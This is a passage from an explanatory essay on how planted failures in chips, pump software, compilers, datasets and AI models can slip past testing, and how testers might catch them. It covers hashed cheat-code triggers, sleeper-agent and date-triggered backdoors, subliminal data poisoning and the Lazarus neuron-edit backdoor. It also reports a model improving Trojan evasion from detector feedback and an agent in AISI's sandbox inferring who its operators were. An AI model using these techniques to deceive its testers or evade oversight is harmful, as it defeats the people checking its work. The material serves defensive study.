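where j is the current density, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A and n depend on the metal and the process. E is the activation energy, roughly how hard it is to get the atoms moving. Suppose a wire has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts and lasts ten years at 55 °C. If a change in the process lowers E to 0.6 and leaves everything else the same, the wire lasts about three and a half months.

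Testers can speed up this wear with heat. By the same formula, at 125 °C the good wire would last about 47 days and the weakened one about two and a half, so a five-day test would tell them apart. Factories don't run such tests on the chips they sell. Shiyanovskii and colleagues explain that production tests use the cheapest equipment and as little time as possible, while even accelerated wear tests take days.

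A buyer could age a sample instead, but the altered process might weaken only some of the chips. If 300 randomly chosen chips all turned out to be good, the Rule of Three would only put the share of bad ones below 1%. Testers also have to choose the right kind of stress. *Hardware Trojan by Hot Carrier Injection* (2009) describes a form of wear in which fast-moving electrons get stuck in a transistor's insulating layer. The paper's figures imply that heat slows this wear slightly. The paper also says that the damage depends on how much the transistor switches, so a chip sitting idle in an oven could come out looking fine.

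A generator that writes only software can also use wear to cause a failure. The pump program could open and close each valve far more often than necessary, so that the valves fail after three years instead of fifteen. Testers running it on the rig for a month wouldn't notice unless they counted the valve movements.

Ageing can also help testers find planted circuits. Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging*, simulated chips whose transistors had slowed with age and ran them faster than their design allowed. Signals then arrived late and produced a pattern of wrong bits in the output. A planted circuit changes this pattern even while it is dormant, because it changes the delays around it. The researchers trained a classifier on the errors of clean chips to recognise chips that differed. It was over 99% accurate on encryption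 circuits, including one where the planted part took up 0.22% of the circuit.

Both kinds of stress were necessary, because ageing alone caused too few errors and running the chip too fast alone missed at least half of the altered chips. The results come from simulated chips with 45-nanometre transistors, though *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have since studied the technique on 14-nanometre ones. The planted circuits were extra logic, so the accuracy figure is little evidence of how well the technique would detect chips whose transistors are merely weak.

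The method requires a clean design to simulate as a trusted reference, but not a clean physical chip. A company that sends its own design to an untrusted factory has such a reference. If an AI system designed the whole chip and included the planted circuit from the start, there is no clean design to compare the chip with.

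## Failures set off by inputs or events that no trial presents

A longer trial doesn't help if the failure depends on an input that the testers never supply. The water company could run the pump program on its rig for ten years, and set the clock to any date, without ever sending the one message that makes the program shut the valves.

### Cheat codes

*Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) gives a small example from chip design. A multiplexer is a circuit that passes on one of several incoming signals. An ordinary one with four inputs has two control wires that select the signal. The malicious version has 64 more control wires, which do nothing unless they carry one particular pattern of ones and zeros.

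Those wires can carry 2^64 patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Testers who tried a billion patterns a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of including the right one. A million machines working in parallel could finish in about five hours. But each extra bit doubles the work, and the designer can easily use 128 bits, which would take the same machines about eleven thousand trillion years.

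Testers try random inputs as well as values where programmers tend to make mistakes, such as zero and the largest number a variable can hold. This helps catch accidental faults, but a designer can choose an unremarkable value to trigger the failure.

The trigger can even look like a normal input. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) considered an attacker who can alter a chip containing a trained neural network but hasn't seen the test data. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, altering about 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to make the network misread an image of the attacker's choice, and the test data didn't reveal the change. They suggest that someone could sell more of a drug by making a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients this way.

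### What a reader of the code can learn

A tester with white-box access might not need to guess which input sets off the failure. If the program compares each input with a stored value, the tester can find that value in the code, enter it, and observe the result.

A designer can prevent this with a one-way hash, a function that turns any input into a number of fixed length and that nobody knows how to run backwards. If s is the trigger and H is the hash function, the program stores only H(s). It computes H(x) for every input x and misbehaves if H(x) equals H(s). Someone reading the code sees H and H(s), but can find s only by trying inputs until one matches.

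A hash can hide a trigger only if there are too many possible inputs to try. If the trigger is a pair of pressure gauge readings, each with a thousand possible values, an ordinary computer could hash all million pairs in about a second. A hash can therefore hide a long, arbitrary code, but not a trigger that pressure gauges would produce by themselves.

The reader can also still see that the program hashes its inputs, compares the result with a fixed number and, if they match, runs code that it otherwise never runs. Some programs do something similar for good reason, for example to check a password. But a pump controller has no obvious reason to hash its pressure readings, and the engineers could reject the controller for that alone. They could also change a copy of the program so that the check always succeeds, and see what it does.

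*Stealthy Opaque Predicates in Hardware* (2019) describes a similar limit for chips. The researchers planted a circuit in an encryption chip that replaces the user's key with a fixed one after a particular input. They then disguised the stored trigger and the fixed key so that neither looked like a constant. They say this protects only the two values, not the trigger mechanism. An engineer could still find the part that makes the comparison, but confirming that it compares against a fixed value would take more work. The researchers also expect that tests designed to produce rare conditions inside the chip would probably set off the trigger.

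An inspector could also detect Waksman's multiplexer from its wiring. Changing one of the 64 extra wires affects the output only if the other 63 already match, which is true of about one pattern in nine billion billion. Waksman's thesis includes a tool that searches for planted circuits by measuring each wire's influence on the output. A trained model is harder to inspect because nobody wrote its weights as readable steps, and cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some triggers in trained models are undetectable.

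### An input that nobody can produce yet

The designer of an ordinary cheat code knows the code, so testers might learn it from the designer. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the diamond in the vault, described a trigger that even the designer doesn't know. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. Christiano imagined an AI model that behaves well until it sees the two primes and then behaves badly.

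Christiano was discussing adversarial training, in which developers train a second AI system, the adversary, to find inputs on which the model misbehaves, and penalize the model for each one. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also considers this method as a way of making a model behave acceptably in deployment as well as in training. In his example, the adversary could understand the model perfectly and still find no such input, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 first. The model only has to multiply two numbers to recognise the answer, so the ease of checking factors helps the designer here instead of the testers.

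A better algorithm or a large quantum computer may one day produce the factors, and websites would presumably publish them. A chatbot that searches the web could retrieve them within hours. The pump program would receive them only if somebody entered them, and its engineers might well question why it contained a 617-digit number.

Testers could try to do without the factors by editing a copy of the model so that it behaves as if it had been given them. The edit might be small if the model contains a simple check followed by bad behaviour. But a designer could spread the check through the model in a scrambled form, and it generally takes a great deal of computation to work out whether two complicated circuits compute the same thing. The method could also raise false alarms. A harmless model that can predict what a hostile opponent would do may need only a small edit to start acting like one.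 And some triggers may never occur, such as an input for which a standard hash function returns all zeros. Such an input probably exists, but nobody knows how to find it.

The Alignment Research Center has worked on another approach, estimating the chance of misbehaviour without finding an example. Suppose the engineers discover that the pump program fails if a hard frost, a power cut and a burst pipe all happen on the same day. If each happens on one day in a thousand and they are independent, all three coincide on one day in a billion. But frost bursts pipes and brings down power lines, so the real figure could be much closer to one in a thousand. For the RSA-2048 model, any mix of inputs the testers could put together would almost certainly not include the factors, so the estimate would be close to zero, and it would be no use once somebody published the factors.

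### Events that testers have to fake

If testers can't produce an event, they can sometimes fake it, so a designer has reason to choose events that are expensive to fake.

Some signs of real use are hard to reproduce in a trial because of their scale. Suppose a test rig plays recorded pressure readings to a program that controls a water pump. In a real water main, opening a valve slightly would change the pressure, but the recorded readings would not respond. A program that made small adjustments and checked for a response could therefore detect the rig. To prevent this, the engineers would have to simulate the whole network, with thousands of households drawing water. An AI model could similarly look for signs that thousands of people are using it for unrelated jobs.

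Digital signatures are even harder to fake. The holder of a secret key can sign a message by attaching a number that anyone can check but nobody else can produce. The engineers can set the rig's clock to 2029, but they can't produce a message that a bank or government office has signed and dated in 2029. They need the signer's help unless they have white-box access and find where the artifact checks the signature, in which case they can put in their own key and sign whatever they like.

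News could also trigger failures in a language model. Its training data ends on some date, so reports of later events are a sign that training is over. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, tested whether models could use this sign. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish past events from future ones using the models' internal activity, with about 90% accuracy. They then trained models to misbehave when shown headlines from after the training data ended.

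Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective at removing this behaviour. It worked less well on models with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model. Price and colleagues took this as early evidence that standard safety training was enough for models of that size. Those models are now old, and the result is only weak evidence that it would be enough for much larger ones.

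*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present from how it uses verb tenses. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, based on how well the model predicts text from different periods, was off by 2.71 years. Models therefore seem to pick up a rough idea of the present, but a trigger that relied on it might go off several months too early or too late.

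Developers test a model after its training data ends, so there is already some real news that the model has never seen. If testers include that news, they will probably catch a model that misbehaves on any new headline. To keep the model from being caught, a more careful designer would have to make it misbehave only on news from after the trials. Testers could invent headlines about 2029, but it isn't clear how convincing they would be. Price and colleagues found that they could change how often the bad behaviour appeared by adjusting the model's internal representation of the date. Testers with white-box access could try this instead of inventing headlines.

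### What a dormant trigger leaves to measure

Testers who can't set off the failure might hope to detect its dormant mechanism in their other measurements. Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) examined this in *TroPUF* for physical unclonable functions, circuits that act as a chip's fingerprint. Such a circuit takes a number, called a challenge, and produces an output that depends on tiny manufacturing variations, so two chips of the same design should produce different outputs for the same challenge.

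They planted failures in four designs of this kind, using three triggers. One was a sequence of three particular challenges, another was a count of uses, and the last was a challenge that gave a chosen result after some scrambling. (The paper calls this scrambling a hash, but it uses an operation that is easy to reverse, so it wouldn't hide the trigger from a reader as a one-way hash would.) Once triggered, the circuit gave the same answer to everything. These are the results for the simplest design with the sequence trigger:

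| Measure | Ideal | Clean | Dormant | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between chips' answers | 50% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 1.2% |
| Share of ones in the answers | 50% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 99.2% |
| Randomness of the answers | 100% | 99.89% | 99.89% | 2.56% |
| Answers that a trained program could predict | 50% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 99.5% |

The other designs and triggers gave similar results. The planted parts made the circuits slightly larger, and any effect on power use was too small to distinguish from estimation error.

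The clean and dormant columns match because, in a simulation, a circuit whose trigger hasn't fired computes exactly what the clean circuit computes. Marcarelli and Rezaei also argue that natural variation between chips helps to hide planted parts, but their experiment couldn't test this because they simulated only the logic, without the physical differences that cause the variation. The figures for size and power are more useful. They suggest that a buyer would have trouble noticing the extra parts without a trusted, clean copy of the design for comparison.

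### The Newag trains

A dispute over trains in Poland may involve a real trigger of this kind. Some Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag, would not run after visits to workshops that compete with Newag for repair work. One of these workshops, SPS, brought in the hacker group Dragon Sector, which examined the trains' software.

The hackers concluded that the software was designed to lock the trains. According to 404 Media's *Polish hackers repaired trains the manufacturer artificially bricked*, it did so if GPS showed that a train had spent a certain number of days at an independent workshop. Mezha reports their claims that the software's list of locations included an SPS hall still under construction, and that a replacement part with an unapproved serial number could also lock a train. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026)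 describes another alleged trigger, a count of days out of service. Rolling Stock World's *Newaggate* quotes Dragon Sector's account that a locked train showed no error code and released its brakes on a start command, but its motors never came on. The group later investigated 29 trains belonging to ten operators.

Newag denies the accusations, calling them slander by competitors and saying that maintenance brings in only about 5% of its revenue, Rolling Stock World reports. *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that the company blames the problems on interference by third parties. Newag (2025) also argues that the hackers broke the law by decompiling the software, because none of them, SPS or the railway concerned was entitled to use it. The company has since sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 11.5 million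 złoty in total, according to Spider's Web, which also reports that experts speak of deliberate locks.

If the hackers are right, ordinary acceptance tests would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. A railway tests a new train on the track and has no reason to leave it in a competitor's workshop for days. Testers could have faked the location fairly easily with equipment that imitates GPS signals, but they would have had to think of doing so. Dragon Sector found the alleged locks by reading the software after the trains had stopped.

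### Who supplies the trigger

A lock like this would suit its designer because a new train doesn't need an overhaul during acceptance tests but will need one later. Conditions so unlikely in trials and so likely in service are hard to find. A designer who doesn't know how the testers work may choose a condition that they happen to try. Misjudging how the artifact will be used may lead a designer to choose a condition that never arises. For example, the pump program could wait forever for a kind of signed message that no one sends to pumping stations.

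A 64-bit trigger code is too rare for random testing to find, but it is also too rare to turn up by chance in service, so someone has to send it. The sender could be a person working with the generator or another copy of the same AI system, but must know the code and have a way to get it to the artifact. The artifact's owner can make this harder by limiting who can send messages to the artifact, or by scrambling inputs before they reach the suspect part so that the code never arrives intact.

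Limiting the inputs also makes testing easier. If the pump program can read only two gauges, each with a thousand possible values, and responds only to the current readings, a rig that runs a thousand tests a second can try every pair in about 17 minutes. This would have caught the pair that burst the water main. If the program reads a third gauge, the same test takes nearly twelve days. If it reads only two but can remember the previous pair, testing every sequence of two pairs takes about 32 years.

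## Harm in properties that evaluators do not measure

A planted failure in a property that nobody measures needs no trigger and can do harm from the first minute of the trial. The program that burst the water main had to work properly for a month first, but the pump program that wears out its valves can do so from the start because nobody at the rig counts valve movements.

The Rule of Three does not protect against harm that evaluators do not measure, because it applies only to failures they notice. An artifact could do such harm on every use and still pass 10,000 trials.

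### Correct output that leaks a secret

Suppose the pump program also sends encrypted reports to the company's head office, using a secret key. Good encryption mixes a fresh random number into each message, so that two identical reports look different to an eavesdropper. Any random number works, so a malicious program could choose numbers that gradually reveal the key in a code that only its designer can read. If each message revealed one bit, a 128-bit key would be fully revealed after 128 messages.

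The cryptographers Young and Yung introduced the study of such malicious implementations, called *kleptography*, in 1996. Russell, Tang and colleagues note in *Cliptography* (2015) that crippling attacks are possible even if nobody can distinguish the program's output from that of a secure reference implementation. In the example, head office decrypts every report correctly. The numbers also pass statistical tests for randomness, because they look random to anyone without the designer's code. Comparing them with a trusted program's numbers doesn't help either, because two honest programs would also choose different random numbers.

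One remedy is to remove the program's ability to choose. Cryptographers have long preferred "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, which come from a public rule, such as taking the digits of pi, so that nobody can pick them for a hidden purpose. Russell and colleagues developed this practice into a general method with proofs. Their results include a digital signature scheme that remains unforgeable even if an attacker has tampered with all its algorithms, including the one that generates the keys.

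Preventing hidden messages is harder outside cryptography. Any choice that a specification leaves open can carry a message, such as whether a valve opens now or two seconds later. The water company could specify every valve movement in advance, but it bought the program to make those choices.

### Harm below the level that people check

Chip designers usually describe what a chip should do, and software turns the description into a list of *standard cells* and the connections between them. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as one that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The cells come from a library, and many checks rely on each cell matching its description there.

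Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, altered the insides of some cells and left the list unchanged. These cells do have a trigger, a sequence of rare signals, but the main protection is that nobody looks inside them. The researchers put 10 or 20 altered cells into each of four designs and tried several ways of finding them:

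- up to 100,000 random tests
- methods that deliberately produce rare conditions in the circuit
- classifiers trained to recognise suspicious circuits
- a commercial tool that checks whether two circuits are equivalent.

None of them detected the altered cells. In the largest design, an encryption unit with about 160,000 gates, 20 altered cells increased the area by 0.05% and the power use by 0.04%. In the smallest, with about 2,000 gates, the increases were 3.6% and 3.0%.

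The last two methods could hardly have succeeded, because they examine the list of cells and the lists were identical. Their failure shows that they miss changes outside the list, but it is little evidence of how well they analyze the list itself. Saravanan and colleagues call for checks on the cells themselves. That seems feasible, since a library cell is tiny compared with a chip and designers use the same one thousands of times.

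Even with a sound library, the factory could swap one cell for another when it makes the chip. Laboratories can check for this by stripping down a sample chip, which destroys it, and comparing electron-microscope images with the design. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed published images of chips from four manufacturing generations, from 90 nanometres down to 28. In every generation they found cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same in the images, and the problem was clearly worst at 28 nanometres. Most of the pairs were a function and its opposite, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. By swapping such cells in a small processor, the researchers built a backdoor that gives a program privileges it shouldn't have and that inspectors working from images like these would not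 see.

Their image analysis did catch every swap that an earlier team had made in the same chips, but that team hadn't looked for cells that matched so closely. So inspection works against a careless attacker. To guard against a careful one, Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid the lookalike cells, a change that has little effect on chip area or performance. They didn't examine whether electrical or functional tests would reveal the swaps.

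In both papers, the chip's designer is honest, and the attacker either supplies the cells or gains access to the design at the factory. If a company asked an AI system to design a cell library, the AI would be in the supplier's position.

### Harm in the tools that people trust

Programmers write source code, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into the lower-level instructions that a machine runs. Reviewers usually read the source code and trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

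In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, describes altering a compiler in two ways. Whenever the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, as compilers often do, it put both alterations into the copy. Thompson compiled this version once and then deleted the alterations from the source code. After that, anyone who read the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler would bring the alterations back.

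In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He expected deliberately planted bugs to be even harder to find at lower levels, such as processor microcode.

Thompson had really done this. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes how the programmer Russ Cox obtained and ran the code, which is 99 lines long with a 20-line script. The altered compiler was about a fifth larger than the clean one. In about 1975, another group at Bell Labs copied Thompson's compiler and noticed that it kept growing as it recompiled itself. The growth came from a bug in his alterations. The group ended up with a clean compiler, although Thompson recalls that they never found the cause.

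His argument works only if there is a single compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a check that uses a second one, an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, it has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
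2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The first result won't match the suspect compiler, because different compilers produce different instructions. But if the source code describes the suspect compiler accurately, the first result and the suspect compiler do the same job and must produce the same output from the same input. The second result should therefore be an exact copy of the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains anything that isn't in its source code, the second result will differ from it. The suspect compiler can't interfere with steps 1 and 2, because nobody runs it in those steps.

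The check works only if the unrelated compiler contains no trick that affects this particular job, though it may contain others. That compiler must also interpret the programming language the way the source code expects. The suspect compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, so it can't, for example, include the current time in its output. The testers also need a trustworthy computer to run the check on and a reliable way of getting the files.

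In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), Wheeler formally proves that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler used in industry. He suggests that the owner could keep the second compiler secret, which would make it extremely difficult for an attacker to prepare for the check.

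So Thompson's conclusion was too pessimistic, but a match only shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. If the source is malicious, the compiler will be too. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could add malicious code to one version of the source and remove it from the next, hoping that nobody reads the malicious version. The compiler built from that version can continue the attack after the source is clean again.

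For the water company, double-compiling could rule out a doctored compiler, but the engineers would still have forty thousand lines of source code they can't fully follow. If the same AI system had written both compilers, the engineers would have much less reason to think the second was free of the first one's tricks.

### Data that looks harmless

An artifact can also be a dataset for training another AI model. Each line may look harmless to a buyer who reads it, but the dataset as a whole may still change the model. Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

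*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They train a second model, the student, on those numbers without showing it the instruction about owls. The student then names owls when asked about animals, and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original work also used computer code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers. That paper found the same effect in models that handle images, and the effect grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

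Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but generally not when they started from different ones. A likely explanation is that a model's animal preferences and the numbers it generates depend on the same weights. If the student starts with the teacher's original weights, training it to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its preferences towards the teacher's. If so, a buyer could avoid the problem by training a model from a different family.

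Later work makes this look less safe. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) mentions some weak transfer between families, possibly because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report modifying the method so that it works whichever model produces the data and whichever model learns from it. Their attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They say that even people who know exactly how the harmful part got into the data can't filter it out. The attack can also plant behaviour that a password switches on, so a model could learn a hidden trigger from a dataset with nothing visibly wrong.

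Draganov and colleagues recommend adding white-box methods and auditing the model after training. An audit would easily find a love of owls if the auditors asked about animals. But they may not know what to ask about, and they won't be able to learn that from the dataset.

### An unexplained half-second

In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that most versions of Linux include. The backdoor interfered with the program that handles remote logins and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the computer.

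Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the packaged releases, so a reviewer who read the public source code wouldn't have seen that line. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by chance in March 2024, after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports trying to log in as a user who didn't exist. The computer correctly refused him with or without the backdoor, but took 0.299 seconds without it and 0.807 seconds with it. A test of whether the right people could log in would have missed this difference. Freund traced the delay to its source before the affected versions had spread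 much beyond pre-release copies of Linux.

People noticed both the XZ backdoor and Thompson's compiler because of side effects that the designers hadn't intended. This is some reason to record general properties such as running time, size and power use, because many kinds of hidden activity change them. But we can't infer from these cases how often hidden harm goes unnoticed, since we only hear about the cases that somebody noticed. Andres Freund, who found the XZ backdoor, also knew roughly how long a login should take. If an AI system delivers a new kind of program, nobody may know how long it should take to run, and half a second of extra work could look like part of the design.

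### When the generator knows what people measure

Suppose there are 20 ways in which a pump program could do harm without an obvious breakdown, and the engineers measure 15 of them. If an accidental fault is equally likely to cause any of the 20, the engineers have a 75% chance of catching it. They have the same chance against a hostile generator that has to guess what they measure. A generator that knows which 15 they measure can choose one of the other five and avoid detection.

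If the engineers add three more measurements, their chance of catching harm that arises by accident or by a guess rises to 90%. Their chance of catching harm from a generator that knows the list is still zero, because it can use either of the two kinds they don't measure. They would have to measure all 20 to change that, and they cannot know that there are 20. They can only add properties that somebody has thought of, and a generator that has read the same engineering standards and textbooks may have a good idea of which those are.

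Extra measurements can still limit the damage. If the generator's five options included bursting the main and wasting a little electricity, measuring for bursts would leave it with a much less harmful option. The engineers would benefit from measuring the worst kinds of harm first, even if they could never list every kind.

A designer can also respond to a new measurement by moving the harm to a property that is still not measured. Saravanan and colleagues put theirs inside the cells because existing detectors did not check them. If laboratories start to compare the cells' shapes, a hostile factory could instead change the doping, the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts. Dorschel and colleagues note that such changes can alter a circuit without showing up clearly in ordinary images. Some microscope techniques reveal doping, but the team expects good enough images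 of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to get.

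## Whether AI systems can build such artifacts, and whether they do

People, many of them researchers testing an idea, planted nearly all the failures described so far. An AI system might be able to build such an artifact when told to, but only if it knows how people will test the result. Or it might be able to build one even without knowing the tests, yet never do so unasked. There is good evidence that current systems can build these artifacts on request. The evidence is weaker on whether they can do it without knowing the tests and whether they do it unasked. The last question matters most to a water company that only ordered a pump program.

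### Building one on request

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described Lazarus, a way to plant a failure in a language model by changing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that do its arithmetic, in *Lazare, veni foras*. Many of a model's neurons hardly affect what it writes on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they stay inactive until a chosen phrase appears in the text the model is reading. Each one then forces the model to write one token of a command, so a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons. If the model works as an agent with access to a computer, the software around it carries the command out.

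The researchers edited seven neurons, out of more than 12,000, in Nemotron-Terminal-8B. They fitted the edit on 23 examples, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of the test conversations that contained the trigger, and in none of the more than 2,000 that didn't. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to alter. Editing six neurons with 23 examples gave a success rate of 51%, which rose to about 84% with some 2,400 examples. These rates come from recorded conversations, so they are weaker evidence of what a triggered agent would do when working freely.

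The trigger can be something that occurs during normal use, without anyone sending it. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent repaired a server as expected for three turns. When the server then returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the computer to download and run an outside program.

Ordinary tests do little to show that a model has been edited. Of 88 computer tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model tried each task only once, so chance could easily produce a gap of four, and a buyer who had never seen the original wouldn't know there was a gap.

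Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with autonomously discovering the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, using the model Opus 4.5. Microsoft's blog post, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, credits Claude with discovering "most of this threat autonomously". TechRadar reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, had asked Claude to investigate whether someone could plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. Lazarus is therefore evidence of what Claude can do on request, but not of what it would do unasked. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

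Papailiopoulos also told Help Net Security (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*) that testers can catch such edits, though they need to compare the weights with the originals to do so reliably. Legitimate further training changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot. Testers would have no trusted original for comparison if a hostile generator had built the model from scratch.

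Kevin Kirkwood, the head of information security at Exabeam, complained to ITPro that Microsoft's article recommended AI auditors without giving their detection rates, false alarms or costs. He is right about the article, but the paper does give detection and false-alarm rates for the harder case, in which the auditor has no original model for comparison. A detector that an AI agent built flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones. If one in a hundred models on a public download site were edited, then at these rates an unflagged model would have only about a 0.1% chance of being edited, but more than nine in ten flagged models would be clean.

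Kirkwood's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the scanner would catch an attacker who designed around it. Zeng and colleagues concede that they tested their detector only on the kind of edits they had made themselves.

Chip researchers have used AI in a similar way for years. They call a planted failure in a chip a *hardware Trojan*, and they make Trojans mainly to test detectors. For a long time they relied on a public collection of 96 examples. In *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning*, Cruz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2022) trained software on known Trojans to find suitable places for similar ones in other chips, but the software still filled in ready-made templates.

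Language models can write Trojans without the templates, working from a chip's description and a sentence or two about the kind of harm wanted. *Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) reported that Trojans written by language models consistently evaded a detection tool. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assembled more than 17,000 chip designs with Trojans written by GPT-4.1. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help a person choose a weak spot in a chip and insert a Trojan there. All of the *CITADEL* Trojans were valid code and went off under the intended conditions. Large-scale random simulation detected none of them, which is unsurprising for rare triggers.

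The GHOST result was weaker than it sounded, because its detector was trained on only 23 designs and ran for more than four hours on some chips without reaching an answer. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an improved version on several thousand designs, and it caught half of the GHOST Trojans it was given.

### Building one without knowing the tests

Sreekumar and colleagues also measured how much a generator benefits from information about how its work is inspected. They asked four language models to plant four kinds of Trojan in each of four chip designs, for 64 combinations. Each altered design had to compile and pass a functional test before it went to the detector. If the detector flagged it, the model received the detector's scores and some advice on evading it, then tried again, with a limit of four attempts in all.

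The share of combinations that got past the detector rose from 12.5% on the first attempt to 36% after four. Most of the improvement came from Claude Opus 4.5, which rose from 12.5% to 68.75%, while GPT-4 and one other model reached 25%. Of Claude's 16 designs, 11 eventually evaded the detector, four never worked, and the detector caught the remaining one on every attempt.

Sreekumar and colleagues describe the overall result as a detection rate of 64%, which overstates the detector's performance. About 40% of the 64 combinations ended in designs that didn't compile or failed the functional test, and the detector itself stopped only about a quarter.

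Some of Claude's improvement may come from having more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 12.5% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 41% of the time. The rest of the improvement is probably due to the feedback, although 16 designs is a small sample. A company that rejects a program and tells the generator what looked suspicious gives it the same kind of feedback.

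The first-attempt figure suggests that hiding a Trojan from an inspector is hard without knowing what the inspector looks for. Passing behavioural tests without knowing what they check is much easier, using a long cheat code or a time bomb.

A generator may also be able to find out what the trials are. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an agent it had put in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the water company let a generator work on the network where the engineers keep their test plans, the generator might not have to guess the trials.

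### When the generator has the trigger

Every trigger so far has been inside the artifact that people test, but the AI system that generates artifacts can also have a trigger. For example, it could write safe pump programs for every customer until an order mentions a particular city, and then write one with a dangerous flaw. That flaw is active from the start and needs no further trigger, so a good test of the program might well find it. But the safe programs written for other customers would be misleading evidence about this one.

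If the trigger is in the artifact, the generator could plant a failure in every program it delivers and still build up an excellent record until the triggers start to fire.

The best-known experiment on generators with triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Other models behaved normally until they saw a marker suggesting deployment, as Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts. Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training, but the planted behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they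 appeared safer even though the planted behaviour remained.

Researchers inserted those triggers on purpose, so the experiment tested whether such a trigger would survive safety training. It does not show how likely one is to arise by itself. The later work with news headlines as triggers found safety training more effective, so persistence seems to depend on the model and the trigger.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, describes a model whose harmful behavior is triggered by the project it is working on. Such a model could have a record of harmless work on thousands of other projects. The article also cites an experiment in which about 20 poisoned examples among 450,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a code-writing model.

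A November 2025 report by the security company CrowdStrike on code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, describes a possible case that nobody set up as an experiment. With no unusual context in the request, 19% of the model's code had severe security holes. The rate was 27.2% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Other subjects that are politically sensitive in China also raised the rate.

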